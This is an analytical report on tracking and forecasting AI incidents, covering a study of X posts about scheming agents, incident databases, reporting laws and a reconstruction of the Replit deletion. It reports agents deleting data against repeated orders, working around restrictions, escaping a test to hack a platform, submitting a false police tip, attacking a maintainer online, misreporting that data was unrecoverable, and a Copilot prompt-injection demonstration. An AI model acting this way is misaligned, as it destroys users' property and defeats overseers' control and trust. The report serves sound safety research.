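| Distinct incidents | 698 |

A cheap language model did the screening, with instructions to keep a post if in doubt. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9 against a written rubric. These are some of the levels:

- **2:** somebody claims that an AI system schemed but provides no evidence.
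- **3:** there is some evidence, but an ordinary error would explain it at least as well.
- **5:** a transcript or screenshot clearly shows misaligned or covert behaviour, and ordinary explanations are less plausible. The evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor.
- **7:** the evidence is strong and verifiable, and would concern a sceptical expert.
- **9:** the evidence is unambiguous and the behaviour is serious, strategic and covert.

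If the model was unsure between two scores at this stage, it had to choose the lower one, the opposite of the instruction for screening.

Finally, software merged posts about the same incident. It grouped posts with similar wording, then compared groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand to make sure each appeared only once.

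Most of the 698 incidents only just qualified. The model gave 516 of them the minimum score of 5, 152 a 6, 29 a 7, one an 8 and none a 9. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The AI Incident Database also lists this case as Incident 1373.

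Most of the harm was small or reversible, but some was serious. One coding agent deleted a site's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' submitted work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the worst cases may have resulted from misunderstood instructions rather than scheming. That distinction matters little for a record of incidents, because the data was lost in either case.

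The posts can also reveal incidents sooner than an edited database. In one of the study's examples, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. This looks like Incident 1542 in the AI Incident Database, dated 23 February 2026. The study's data collection ended less than three weeks after that date, while the database's editors created their entry between May and July.

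### How reliable the scores are

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the model's scoring by having two experts score 52 posts with the same rubric. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.70. The researchers then tested nine language models against the experts' consensus, usually the average of their two scores. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely, with a kappa of 0.77.

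This doesn't mean that the model was better than an expert, because an average of two people's scores is less erratic than either person's and so is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, which slightly inflates that model's score.

A larger problem is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to cover every behaviour they were interested in, along with some irrelevant posts, rather than at random. In the real data, fewer than one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more, so if the model wrongly gave a score of 5 to just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 would be false positives. A check of 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Having experts score 100 posts drawn at random from the 895 would be more useful.

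Experts and models can also agree about a post that is fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a post could mislead them:

- the screenshot is doctored;
- the user exaggerates or leaves out context;
- the behaviour was an ordinary error;
- the transcript comes from an experiment rather than normal use.

Their main defence against all four is the scoring prompt, which tells the model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims. They looked into the background of some incidents but did not verify most. Links to shared conversations are safer because users can't edit them, but much of what coding agents do happens outside a chatbot and is visible only in screenshots. The researchers accept that some reports may be false and compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report their own reactions to medicines. Doctors don't treat each card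 as proven, but a sudden cluster is a reason to investigate.

### Why the count rose

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, and the number of negative posts about AI in general grew by a factor of 1.3, so more talk about AI on X can't account for the whole increase.

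Several explanations remain. Companies released many new agents during those months, including the open-source OpenClaw, so people were giving AI systems more access to their files and accounts. The models may have become more inclined to misbehave, or users may have become better at documenting it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't separate these explanations. They would need to know how many interactions went well, and only the AI companies have that information.

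Later figures don't show a steady rise. The think tank now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), the observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's total. That puts June's total at little more than half the 319 cases the study found in the month to mid-March. Either the number of cases fell in the spring and then rose again, or the observatory has changed how it counts.

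The OECD's monitor then recorded a news story about the July figures as an AI incident. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026) is a single entry for a story about more than 300 cases. The model's explanation, that the story describes "multiple realized harms", is true. But a forecaster trained on this entry would learn to predict the publication of a monthly report rather than the harms it covers.

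### Written rubrics instead of missing labels

Ning and colleagues used multiple instance learning because they had labels for runs of days but not for individual articles. A language model with a rubric can now score each article directly. Haman's cheap models could code 50,000 social media posts for a few dollars, so scoring the 44,000 Mexican articles in the 2016 study would be affordable, even though articles are longer than posts.

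This solves some of the problems with the nested model. Each article's score depends only on that article, not on the rest of the day's news. The model can also produce a sentence explaining the score, which an analyst can check against the article. It doesn't need past incidents to learn from, which is a great advantage when there are so few examples.

Writing a rubric that people apply consistently is hard, though. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents using the same instructions as the models. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31 on the same kappa scale. Several models matched or beat that figure, but it is a low standard because the experts disagreed so often.

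The experts agreed more, at 0.56, on which of the EU AI Act's risk levels applied, but four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus matched the experts' level of agreement. But the researchers had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so they plan to test them on others. Risk levels were also hard to label in RiskNet, where the model that Zhang and colleagues used to label the whole dataset chose the right one of four levels only 54% of the time.

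Even a perfectly consistent rubric would not replace everything that multiple instance learning did. The nested model learned its scores from later events, so it could pick up signs that nobody had thought of. Today's rubrics don't use later events, so a high score means that a post or article appears to describe an incident, but doesn't predict another one.

Someone could instead write a rubric for early signs. It might give a high score to a repeated fault in a product still in use, and a low score to a fault the company has fixed. The rubric would be a theory of what leads to incidents, so it would need testing. Suppose 15% of high-scoring articles were followed by an incident within 30 days. That would be strong support for the rubric if the figure for low-scoring articles about similar companies was 3%. If that figure was also 15%, then even a rubric whose scores looked sensible to an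 analyst would be useless for forecasting.

Such a test could check a suggestion by Shaffer Shane and colleagues that a rise in minor misbehaviour, such as agents ignoring instructions, could warn of more serious incidents, as near misses do in aviation. The idea is plausible, but five months of data with almost no serious cases can't show whether it is true.

The two methods could also work together. A language model would score each article on a few questions, such as whether the fault had occurred before and whether the system could affect people's safety. A simple statistical model would then learn from the outcome record how much weight to give each answer. With so few incidents, learning five or six weights would be much more realistic than learning the nested model's 300, and an analyst could interpret each one.

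### Forecasting AI incidents

No published system appears to forecast individual AI incidents from the news. Existing work either describes trends in whole categories of incidents or estimates how far a danger has developed.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and separates themes with a growing share of coverage from those whose share comes and goes or declines. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats the number of reported incidents as a noisy signal, as epidemiologists treat reported cases of a disease, and uses it to infer which phase a type of incident is in. Its examples are self-driving vehicles and deepfake fraud. Each phase calls for a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and sustained enforcement.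 A regulator could use this to decide which problem to work on, but not to predict which company is likely to have the next incident.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale of five warning levels. At Level 0, there are no signs that people are losing control of AI systems. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. If even a few of the 698 incidents from X are genuine, the world is already past Level 1. The scale doesn't predict when or where the next incident will happen, so it is more like a threat level than an EMBERS alert.

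*Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest existing work to a news-based forecaster of AI incidents. It uses news about international affairs to anticipate cyberattacks. Earlier systems mostly relied on features that researchers had chosen by hand, and the paper claims to be the first study of language models for this purpose. Its method is based on the idea that news can reveal attackers' motives, since states and their allies often launch cyberattacks after a public conflict. The same idea could apply to AI incidents in which people misuse a system for political ends, such as deepfakes before an election. It is much less useful for incidents that nobody intended, such as a coding agent deleting a database.

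## What the record of AI incidents leaves out

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise even while AI becomes safer to use, because it depends on three things:

reported count = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability

Exposure is how much people use a system, and harm per use is how often a use ends in harm. Reporting probability is the chance that an incident that happened enters the record. An incident database gives only the reported count. Here is an example with invented numbers:

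| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million uses | 15 | 10 | × 0.67 |
| Total harms | 150 | 200 | × 1.33 |
| Share reported | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Reports | 30 | 60 | × 2 |

Usage doubled and the probability that a harm was reported rose by half, so reports would have tripled if harm per use had stayed the same. Reports only doubled, so harm per use fell by a third (2 / (2 × 1.5) = 0.67). Total harm still rose. A regulator might care most about total harm, while someone deciding whether to use the product would care about harm per use.

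Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not explain a 4.9-fold rise in reports on X of AI systems scheming. The rise could have happened even if the systems schemed no more often per use, provided people were using agents 3.8 times as much and had become 1.3 times as likely to post about such behaviour.

Reports can also lead to more reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a 2026 post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Software that monitors the news could count that article as new evidence of fraud, although it came from a blog post about incidents already in the database.

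### Press reports against collision reports

California's reporting rules for self-driving cars allow a rare check on press coverage of AI incidents. Companies that test the cars on public roads must report any collision to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. The paper gives the comparison's length as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

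The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", using each record separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, giving a kappa of only 0.062. This slightly understates the agreement, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. That put those months in a phase that the collision reports never produced, so they could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, which is better but still poor agreement.

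Some of the mismatch comes from comparing different kinds of events. The database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas, which have a human supervisor, while the state's reports include collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. A fairer test of press coverage would compare only California crashes of similar severity. But a forecaster using the unfiltered database would still face the whole mismatch.

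Reporting delays also make recent months in the database look safer than they were. The 75 self-driving car incidents in the database, which go back to 2014, had a mean reporting delay of 170 days. Deepfakes reach the database faster, with a median delay of one day since 2021, probably because a deepfake is usually public from the start.

Incident counts also leave out mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. The researchers conclude that more driving, rather than worse safety, explains the incidents. That may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in safety.

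The researchers nevertheless argue that a person who knows the industry can use the database to make "grounded declarations of incident risk". They base this on their own reading of the entries. They set aside the Teslas and found that most of the remaining incidents were in California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect changes in mileage. They identified three turning points from the reports: the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023.

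These events did matter, and the collision reports show shifts within six months of the last two. But the researchers did not convene a panel of experts, and they had already analysed the collision reports themselves. Their assumption about safety also rules out the possibility that the cars had become more dangerous, which is what a forecaster would most want to know. They acknowledge that their reasoning finds changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. So the case supports the narrower claim that an expert can use the database to work out when and where a technology spread. A convincing test of the broader claim would need experts who had never seen the collision reports.

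### How composite entries distort a count

A single entry in an incident database can describe one case or thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many cases each matching entry covered. They also searched the OECD's monitor and manually removed duplicates and composite entries, which cover many cases at once.

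| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated cases | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: cases after removals | 1 | 4 |

Both 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database concern individual suicides. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concern individuals, three report safety tests and three are composites. Two of the composites account for nearly all the increase. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a review of chatbot personas that promote harm. Judging by the round numbers, the other ten entries probably add up to only about 14 to 25 cases.

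If OpenAI had published nothing, the record would have looked better, but no user would have been safer. A forecaster can reduce this distortion by keeping composite entries out of the outcome record, as Mengesha and colleagues did with the OECD's data. That makes the count steadier but leaves only one case in 2024 and four in 2025, which is almost nothing to learn from.

### What a company finds and what it discloses

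OpenAI could make that statement because it can search its users' conversations, which outsiders can't. Outsiders also can't see what happens in a company's own tests. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

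In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had the tip in July but presumably could not tell that an AI system had written it. Anthropic ran the model but did not notice what it had done. A journalist or database editor had nothing to find, so any record of outcomes compiled in August would have left the incident out.

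The one relevant fact outsiders had was Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had reached real computers during tests. A reader could reasonably have guessed from this that more cases would come to light. But the false tip had probably gone to the police by then, so even a correct forecast in August would have come too late.

Even after the disclosure, outsiders can't tell how many actions Anthropic's review missed or why the models acted as they did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that current incident databases rely on voluntary, mostly public information. They usually lack an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and its browsing history. Without these, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent misunderstood its task or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The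 paper recommends that developers keep such logs and give them to investigators on request.

Companies can also miss incidents in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Human reporting works when a customer notices a fault, but it works badly when the only person affected is a stranger who receives a plausible message.

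The chance that an incident gets reported depends on how hard the company looks for incidents as well as how much it publishes. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents. One reviews all its logs, finds eight and publishes them all. The other reviews a tenth of its logs, finds one and decides not to publish it. The record shows eight incidents at the more careful company and none at the other. Anthropic's frequent appearances in the AI Incident Database may partly reflect this kind of effort, but we can't tell how much from the database alone.

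### What the law requires

Reporting laws could make the record less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. The table covers four reporting duties. Its sources are the EU AI Act's *Article 73*; the text of California's SB 53 at Counsel Stack; for the EU's code of practice, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025); and for New York's RAISE Act, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

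| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or widespread legal breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish | No |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office | No duty to publish | Yes, since August 2025 |
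| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | Exempt from records requests | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State government | Exempt from records requests | No, starts 1 January 2027 |

An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, treats the reporting duty in Article 73 as postponed too, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some online copies of Article 73 still give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems. Illinois has also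 passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The definitions are narrow. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a "serious incident" in the EU has to lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York has adopted the same definition. It covers four situations:

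- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

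In New York, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Of the four situations, only deception by a model can be reportable before anyone is harmed, so these laws will add few near misses to the record.

In SB 53's first year, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The false police tip would presumably have fallen outside the law too, since it injured nobody.

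A tighter deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much either. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by requiring companies that sign it to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and to give users and third parties a way to report them.

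The reports would be very useful to a forecaster who could see them. California's form has fields for the date of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. The European Commission's template has separate fields for the start date, end date and date of detection, so a forecaster could measure lead time to the event itself. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes a schedule of further reports every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolution, which would let analysts correct early mistakes.

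But hardly any of this will reach the public. Anyone can submit a report through California's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but nobody can obtain one with a records request. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may receive copies, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state will produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Forecasters can't use it as an outcome record because it won't link any incident to a company. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports in the EU go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them.

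### What selective reporting does to a ranking

A ranking of companies by risk can still be correct when the record is missing incidents. Suppose Company A has a 0.10 chance of an incident in a given month and Company B has a 0.20 chance. If half of each company's incidents enter the record, their risks appear to be 0.05 and 0.10. Both estimates are too low, but B still ranks above A, so an analyst who starts at the top of the list reviews the companies in the same order as with a complete record.

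Now suppose that A's incidents enter the record with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.3.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reporting probability | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Risk according to the record | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The order has reversed because A's incidents are three times as likely to be reported, while B's true risk is only twice as high. This happens whenever the gap in reporting is larger than the gap in risk. More data of the same kind would increase the model's confidence in the wrong order.

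Testing the model against the same record won't reveal the mistake, because the model will score well for ranking A first and lose points for correct alerts about B when the incidents go unreported. If 40 of 100 alerts about B are correct but only 30% of B's incidents are reported, the evaluators will confirm 12 alerts and calculate a precision of 12% instead of 40%.

A news-based system is especially vulnerable to uneven press coverage, because its inputs and outcomes come from the same newspapers. Journalists write more articles of every kind about a company they follow closely, and they uncover more of its incidents. A model could therefore learn to predict incidents from heavy coverage. Its candidate precursors would then be signs of press attention, even if each one looked plausible to an analyst.

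One precaution is to rank articles or weeks separately for each company. If the probability that a company's incidents are reported stays roughly constant, underreporting doesn't change the order of its weeks. Separate rankings don't show an analyst which company to worry about, and the method fails when a company's reporting suddenly changes, for example after it begins to review its logs.

### Press bias in protest data

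Protest records are selective too. The GSR relied on a small set of newspapers, and newspapers are less likely to cover small marches than large ones.

The bias does less damage in protest forecasting. Marches take place in public, their organisers usually want coverage, and whether they get it depends largely on things an analyst can observe, such as size and location. Government analysts also cared most about protests large enough to make the news, so missing a march of thirty people mattered little to them. With AI, a serious incident may be missing from the record because of a decision inside the company responsible. Press coverage of AI harms is also selective. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are chronic or spread thinly over many people.

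Protest forecasters can sometimes get their outcome data without relying on the press. The study of Bolivian roadblocks took its outcomes from official road records. The collision reports provide a similar record for self-driving cars, but most kinds of AI incident have none.

### Estimating what is missing

Estimates of exposure can show whether a rising count of incidents reflects more use or more danger. Mengesha and colleagues made such an estimate for chatbots and self-harm. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, whose number grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They kept the roughly 18% who live in the US and used web traffic to scale the result up to cover other chatbots. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues also inferred, from OpenAI's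 published figures on how well its models responded, that the share of poor responses fell from about 60% in 2024 to 8% by the end of 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Poor responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, harm per conversation fell by 44% while total harm grew by two thirds. The AI Incident Database recorded two cases for 2024, which would be about one in a million of the conversations that went wrong, so no one could have detected either change from the incident count.

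The estimate is still rough. After allowing for errors in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at 58.6%, and the probability that both rose at 9.8%. They could not classify the remaining 31.6%. The estimate also assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for the companion apps popular with teenagers. Most of the key figures come from OpenAI, so the estimate relies heavily on company statements even though the method is meant to reduce that reliance.

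Exposure is even harder to estimate for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't publish their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates exposure from the number of stars developers gave eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure interest in a tool, and nobody knows how closely that interest tracks the number of scams.

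An easier method is to look at each theme's share of all coverage, as the OECD does in its study of trends. This removes the effect of growth in AI news overall, but shares can also mislead. If reports on privacy rise from 40 out of 100 to 50 out of 200, their share falls from 40% to 25% even though their number has grown.

Another remedy is to treat unrecorded cases as unknown instead of safe. Methods for "positive and unlabelled" data do this, with recorded incidents as the positive cases. The simplest version assumes that every incident has the same chance *c* of entering the record. The model estimates the probability of a recorded incident, and dividing this by *c* gives the probability of an incident, recorded or not. If *c* is 0.3, an estimate of 0.06 becomes 0.20, which is Company B's true risk.

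Dividing every score by the same *c* corrects the probabilities but leaves the ranking unchanged. With *c* set to 0.5 for both companies, A would have a risk of 0.18 and B a risk of 0.12, so the order would still be wrong. Correcting it requires a separate reporting probability for each company, which can't be estimated from the record alone. A score of 0.09 could mean a risk of 0.10 with nine in ten incidents reported, or a risk of 0.30 with three in ten reported. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as an independent audit of a sample of each company's logs.

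Mandatory records are the best remedy where they exist. California's collision reports work well because they cover minor events, come with mileage data and are open to researchers. The new AI laws mainly cover severe events, keep the reports confidential and don't require companies to publish how much people use each model. California's yearly summaries of AI incidents might still help a little. If a summary counted ten critical safety incidents and the press had reported four of them, a forecaster could estimate the probability that the press reports an incident at 0.4. That estimate would apply only to the kinds of incident the law covers, and it would be too high if companies had failed to notice some of their own incidents.

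## Which AI incidents give warning signs that outsiders can see

Even a complete record of past AI incidents would be little help in forecasting from the news if nothing about them appeared in public beforehand. The case for copying the protest method rests on three premises:

1. An incident develops through stages rather than happening all at once.
2. At least one of those stages becomes public before the harm.
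3. Reports of that stage differ from ordinary news about AI.

If any of these conditions fails for a kind of incident, a model can still learn how often that kind happens, but giving it more articles won't improve its forecasts.

Large protests satisfy all three premises. Organisers need a crowd, so they announce the place and time. A call to gather in a named square on a named day looks different from other political news. Such calls produced around 68% of EMBERS's alerts during the Brazilian protests of June 2013. Spontaneous protests don't satisfy the last premise, because the first report of an event that triggers a protest looks much like reports of the many events that don't.

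Like protests, many AI incidents develop through stages. Before a coding agent can delete a company's data, somebody has to release it and give it access to the data. The agent has often made smaller mistakes by then. The comparison with protests is weaker when it comes to publicity. Fraudsters have to keep a planned deepfake call secret to get the money. Developers publicise new products but have little reason to publicise faults, which can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

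Other industries have rules that help reveal the early stages of incidents. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. AI has no similar rules, so early stages mostly become public when users complain, researchers demonstrate an attack or people sue, and each of these groups sees only part of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of a single incident may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and developers who build on a model, so no one organisation sees them all.

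Even a public warning sign may not stand out, because people complain every day that a chatbot has made something up or that a coding tool has broken their program. A forecaster has to find the few complaints that point to something worse.

### Four kinds of AI incident

Muthiah and colleagues sort protests into a grid by whether the cause and the timing are known, and the same grid roughly works for AI incidents.

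| Kind of AI incident | Closest kind of protest | Public signs | Who publishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring harm from a deployed product | Recurring | Complaints, lawsuits, collision reports | Customers, courts, regulators, local press |
| Misuse after a tool's release | Planned | The release itself, demonstrations of attacks, first small cases | Developers, security researchers, fact-checkers |
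| Failures of agents given new permissions | Spontaneous | Release notes, bug reports, near misses | Software companies and their users |
| Events inside a developer | Black swan | System cards, disclosures of earlier events | Developers and outside testers |

Recurring harm is the easiest to forecast. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that companies testing self-driving cars in California reported at least one collision every month from January 2019 onward, so a forecaster could safely predict another collision next month without reading any news. News is more useful when something changes. Cruise had six to eight collisions a month before it suspended operations in October 2023 and almost none afterwards, and anyone who read about the suspension could have predicted the drop.

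A tool's release has a public date, as a planned protest does, but later misuse of the tool doesn't. Researchers can still give outsiders some warning by showing that an attack is possible. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak data without the user clicking on anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records this as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm, because nobody had documented harm to a customer. This distinction, like the OECD's between hazards and incidents, lets a forecaster treat the demonstration as a possible precursor.

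Forecasting damage by an agent with new permissions is like forecasting a protest by a crowd with a long-standing grievance. A forecaster may know that the agent can access live data and sometimes ignores instructions, but not which task will lead it to do damage.

Outsiders have the least information about events inside a developer. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) collects 22 incident reports, and its references include accounts by Anthropic, the testing company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, all describing events that had already happened. The references also include a news story about growing doubts over a claim that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian Medicare website, so reports from other sources may be unreliable.

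A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its testing, can reveal a bad tendency before many people use the model, but it can't show when an incident will happen. Sometimes even the developer doesn't foresee the problem. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

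### The Replit deletion, traced backwards

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes, repeating this eleven times in capital letters.

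Heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation from Lemkin's screenshots. The agent wrote that it had seen an apparently empty database, "panicked" and run a database command without permission. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked.

The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the deletion to 18 July. The table shows what an outsider could have known before then. The 2024 case comes from Ezell and colleagues, and Lemkin's posts come from The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

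| Days before | Date | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 19 April | In 2024, an agent with access to a user's computer had made it unusable. Replit users were asking how to keep test and live data apart, and one had complained that the agent changed the database directly. |
| 30 | 18 June | Replit apps still used one database for both testing and live data. |
| 10 | 8 July | Researchers had demonstrated the Copilot attack in June. Lemkin's project had apparently not begun. |
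| 6 | 12 July | Lemkin published a first, enthusiastic blog post about Replit. |
| 1 | 17 July | Lemkin called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". |

The complaints in April showed the underlying cause three months ahead, and anyone who read them could have warned that an agent with direct access to live data would eventually delete some of it. But nothing suggested that it would happen to Lemkin. He called 17 July "Day 7", so his project probably started around 11 July, and a forecaster ten days before the deletion would have had no project to warn about.

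The first specific signs came too late to be much use. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent gave Lemkin false or half-true statements on Day 8, and he discovered the deletion on Day 9. Heise reports that he had also switched from Claude Opus 4 to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, apparently for cost and performance reasons. Nobody has shown whether the switch made a difference.

The April complaints look like precursors partly because this search started from the deletion and worked backwards. To judge how well such complaints predict incidents, a forecaster would need to know how often users complained and no incident followed. No such count appears to exist, but similar complaints are easy to find. In *Agent deleted databases will'y-nilly*, an undated thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes an agent deleting databases because they didn't match the script that had created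 them. Other users replied with advice about settings and backups, and no one in the thread mentioned a wider incident. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a Replit user reports that the agent deleted a customer's database twice.

These complaints also show how hard it is to separate warning signs from outcomes. Lost data can count as harm to property under the OECD's definition, so each of these users may have had an AI incident. Lemkin, a well-known founder, posted about the deletion as it unfolded, and news outlets reported it. A warning in April would probably have come true many times before July if small losses count as incidents, but most of the complaints were false alarms if only publicised losses count.

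A fair test would start from the complaints. Researchers could collect every forum post from the first three months of 2025 in which someone reported that a coding agent had changed or deleted data without permission. They would then check what share of those products had a recorded incident in the next 90 days and compare it with the share among products with no complaints, allowing for differences in how much each product was used.

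A warning in April could have been useful even without identifying a customer or a date, because Replit did not need to know whose data was at risk to separate apps' development databases from their live ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that change within 72 hours of the incident, with the agent restricted to the development database by default. SaaStr believes this would have prevented the deletion entirely.

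### Deepfakes and the March 2022 break

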